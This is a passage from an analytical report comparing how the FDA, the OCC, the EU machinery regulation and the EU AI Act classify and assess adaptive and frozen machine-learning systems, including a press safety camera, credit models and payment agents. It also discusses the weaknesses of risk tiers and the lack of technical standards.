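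Files on foundation models would address a problem that device makers share with banks, which is that they know little about the models inside their products. The FDA already accepts master files, in which a supplier gives the agency confidential details of a component and allows device makers to refer to them. If a foundation model's developer described its training data and tests in such a file, FDA reviewers could read information that the developer would not give to a device maker. This would help if the model stayed the same, but developers often replace their models, and a file on last year's version could give reviewers false confidence in this year's. The device maker would also still be responsible for analysing the hazards of a component whose file it could not read.

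The agency has not turned the paper into a review procedure, so it has no results by which to judge these ideas. A maker who applies today goes through the existing device routes and can use a predetermined change control plan only for changes specific enough to describe in advance.

### Third-party assessment under the machinery regulation

The EU's machinery regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, is binding law that applies from 20 January 2027 and covers safety functions that use machine learning. For one group of these functions, it requires an outside body to assess each product, whatever standards the maker has followed.

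The press camera detects people in order to protect them, which puts it on a list of higher-risk products. If a programmer wrote the camera's rules by hand, its maker can carry out the assessment if it applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Outside assessment is compulsory for a second list, which has only six categories. Two of them concern "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensures a safety function: one covers components sold separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine. An adaptive camera is on this second list, so its maker must go to a notified body, usually for an examination of the design or for approval and surveillance of the company's whole quality system.

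The frozen camera is harder to place. "Self-evolving" suggests a system that changes in service, which the camera does not. But the phrase also includes "partially", and the camera's behaviour was produced by machine learning. The preamble contrasts self-evolving systems with software that cannot learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automatic functions. The camera fits neither description well, since it cannot learn in service but nobody programmed it to recognise a person. A cautious maker would go to a notified body anyway, and may have to, because self-assessment depends on harmonised standards that cover the whole product, and existing functional safety standards do not give a complete method for a neural network.

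The regulation also sets design requirements for control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- The system must record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

The maker's risk assessment must also cover hazards that could arise later from the intended evolution of the system's behaviour. For the adaptive camera, the maker must consider what it might learn to ignore, such as a still, upright shape in the corner where a coat usually hangs. For the agentic version, the limit on task and movement space would require the maker to specify where the trolleys may go and whether the agent may restart the press. The required record of decisions would help investigators after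 an accident and give the maker evidence for the next version.

The regulation is a considerable advance on ISO/TR 22100-5, whose scope clause leaves out safety systems that use AI. However, it sets the level of scrutiny partly by technique, which the OCC tries to avoid. A camera system with hand-written detection software and one with learned software can protect the same worker from the same press, yet only the learned one may have to go to an outside body for assessment regardless of the standards its maker followed. There is a reasonable argument for this, because assessors know much more about how hand-written detection fails. But a hand-written system would have an easier route to market even if it missed more people.

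The requirements are untested in use because no machine has yet had to comply with them. The first notified bodies to examine a self-evolving safety component will have no harmonised standard for it.

### The AI Act's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act applies across industries and bases most of its duties on how a system is used. Its definition of AI allows for adaptation after release but does not require it, so the Act can cover both frozen and adaptive models. The preamble excludes software that only carries out rules defined by people. The OCC's simple transaction agent would therefore fall outside the Act, however much money it could move.

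The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk by one of two routes. It lists certain uses, including recruitment, exam marking and judging whether a person is creditworthy. It also covers AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, if product law requires an outside assessment. Most AI medical devices qualify by the second route.

In July 2026, lawmakers amended the Act to delay duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The political agreement behind the amendment, reached in May, also removed machinery from the Act's direct application. The European Commission can instead add requirements for high-risk AI under the machinery regulation, so the press camera's maker should not have to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules.

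The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, check that its data are suitable, write technical documentation, and design the system to log events automatically. The system must also be appropriately accurate and let people oversee it effectively, which includes helping them avoid relying on it too much. After release, the provider must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents. A provider that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher if it is a large company.

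One requirement specific to systems that keep learning is that their developers must remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a credit model rejects most applicants from one district, the bank never finds out how many of them would have repaid. When the model retrains on the bank's own loans, it has almost no evidence that could correct its predictions for the district. The bank could collect that evidence by approving a small random sample of the applicants the model would have rejected, at the cost of a few more bad loans.

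The same bank's other systems come out quite differently from the way they do in the US guidance.

| System | US model guidance, April 2026 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Learned credit score for individuals | In scope | High-risk |
| Fraud model that retrains every night | In scope | Not high-risk, because the Act makes an exception for detecting financial fraud |
| Language model that reads income from payslips | Out, as generative AI | Possibly high-risk, depending on whether its task is merely preparatory and whether it profiles people |
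| Rule-based agent that pays invoices | Out | Outside the Act |

The provider of a credit-scoring system can assess its own compliance, so "high-risk" does not always mean that an outsider reviews the system. An AI medical device that needs review by a notified body under medical device law will also be reviewed by one under the AI Act. How much independent scrutiny a system gets depends on existing product law at least as much as on its risk tier.

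A high-risk system already on the market when the Act's duties begin is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. A bank with an old credit model therefore has a reason to leave it unchanged, much as makers of medical devices freeze a model to avoid another review. For an adaptive system, someone will have to decide whether learning alone can count as a significant design change.

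### How the five approaches differ

| Document | Is it binding? | What sets the burden | Evidence it asks for | Has anyone tested it in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC framework | No, and it sets no expectations | Consequence, transfer of agency and human oversight | None required; examiners may look at purpose, controls, tests and monitoring | Barely; published in November 2026 |
| State examiners' guide | No | Risk tiers | Answers to questions, and documents an examiner may request | Barely; published in September 2026 |
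| FDA discussion paper | No | Not settled | Ideas include competency assessment, monitoring and foundation model files | No |
| Machinery regulation | Yes, from January 2027 | Whether machine learning with self-evolving behaviour ensures a safety function | Risk assessment, technical file, decision records and outside assessment | No |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly the use, and whether product law requires outside assessment | Risk management, data checks, documentation, logs and monitoring | No |

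### Tiers as judgement calls

All these schemes depend on someone classifying each system correctly. According to Morrison Foerster, the factors relevant to the OCC's classification could include the consequence of a decision, whether it can be reversed, its effect on customers, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and its links to other systems. These factors often support different ratings. One examiner might rate the invoice agent as moderate because banks can sometimes recall a payment, while another might rate it as high because a fraudster will have emptied the account before anyone requests a recall.

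The way an assessor combines the factors can matter as much as the ratings. Suppose a bank scores each system from 1 to 3 on consequence, transfer of agency and lack of human oversight. An assistant that advises traders on very large interest rate positions scores 3, 1 and 1, because a trader makes every decision. A chatbot that refunds card fees of up to $30 by itself scores 1, 3 and 3. If the bank averages the scores, the chatbot gets 2.3 and the trading assistant 1.7, so the chatbot receives more scrutiny. If the bank uses consequence alone, the trading assistant receives more. The OCC's tiering method is only illustrative, so two banks could each make a reasonable choice and rank these systems in opposite orders.

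Even the chatbot's score of 1 for consequence is doubtful. A single $30 refund is trivial, but if customers discover a phrase that always produces one and 100,000 of them use it, the bank loses $3 million. An assessor who considers one decision at a time will underestimate the harm from a system that makes the same mistake many times.

Broad tiers can also hide differences between the systems in them. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) illustrates this with the credit ratings of the early 2000s. Markets and regulators treated everything rated AAA as low risk, from sound corporate bonds to securities built from layers of riskier mortgage debt. The rating was convenient for banks, investors and regulators, so few had reason to question it. A "medium" tier for AI could be convenient in the same way. If fifty banks use the same supplier's income extractor and each rates it as medium, one bad update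 could distort lending at all fifty on the same day, and no individual rating would reflect that shared risk.

Agents make this worse when they work together. American Banker argues that errors spread when one agent's output becomes the next one's input, and cites a finding by Galileo AI that a single compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. The figure is weak evidence about any real bank, because Galileo sells tools for testing AI systems and the result depends heavily on how the agents are connected. The concern is still sound, since a bank could divide a high-risk process among five agents, classify each as low-risk because its task is small, and never assess the whole process. The OCC includes interdependencies among its factors, so an examiner has reason to ask about this, but the bank normally sets the boundaries of each assessment first.

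Human oversight is perhaps the easiest factor to overrate. In Tempe, Uber could have described its test car as closely supervised because an operator sat at the wheel throughout the trip. A bank that lowers a system's tier because an employee watches it should have evidence that the employee notices errors. It could, for instance, insert known mistakes and count how many the employee catches.

These are good reasons to distrust small differences between tiers, but tiers are still useful. Functional safety has always relied on such judgement. To choose a SIL, engineers estimate how badly somebody could be hurt, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way, and competent teams sometimes disagree. A scheme can still work when teams disagree about borderline systems, if it reliably separates the invoice agent from the drafting model.

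### Assessors without standards to apply

The more serious difference from functional safety is that the newer schemes have tiers but little that corresponds to the failure targets and tables of techniques in IEC 61508. Once engineers have chosen SIL 2, that standard gives them both, and an assessor can check the result against them. Under the newer schemes, an examiner may conclude that a payment agent is high-risk and deserves stronger testing, but have no agreed figure for how many wrong payments are acceptable.

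Lawmakers acknowledged this problem when they delayed the AI Act. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 largely because the harmonised standards meant to turn the Act's general duties into technical requirements were late. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, for instance, but a maker of credit-scoring or diagnostic software needs a more definite requirement to design for. Until the standards are ready, each notified body has to decide what is appropriate. Two bodies could ask for very different amounts of evidence for the same device, and a maker can choose which one to approach.

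The machinery regulation creates a similar difficulty sooner. A notified body that receives the adaptive press camera in January 2027 could look to ISO/IEC TR 5469, but that report limits learning in service to systems with no effect on safety. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in development. The notified body could refuse the camera, but then a rule that includes adaptive systems would exclude them in practice. It could instead accept a careful argument that the camera's learning cannot take it outside tested limits, as a notified body might for the heart monitor with a bounded alarm threshold.

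Waiting for complete standards before assessing anything would leave the most consequential systems to the general duties, which mostly take effect after harm. Assessors can also do some useful work without a standard for the model itself. Without knowing why a language model makes mistakes, an examiner can ask how large a payment it can send, how long it would take somebody to notice a wrong one, and whether the bank has ever tried to switch it off. The bank can lower a payment agent's tier by reducing its permissions. This helps much less with the press camera, because its person-detecting function no longer serves as a safety function if it is not allowed to decide when to stop the press.
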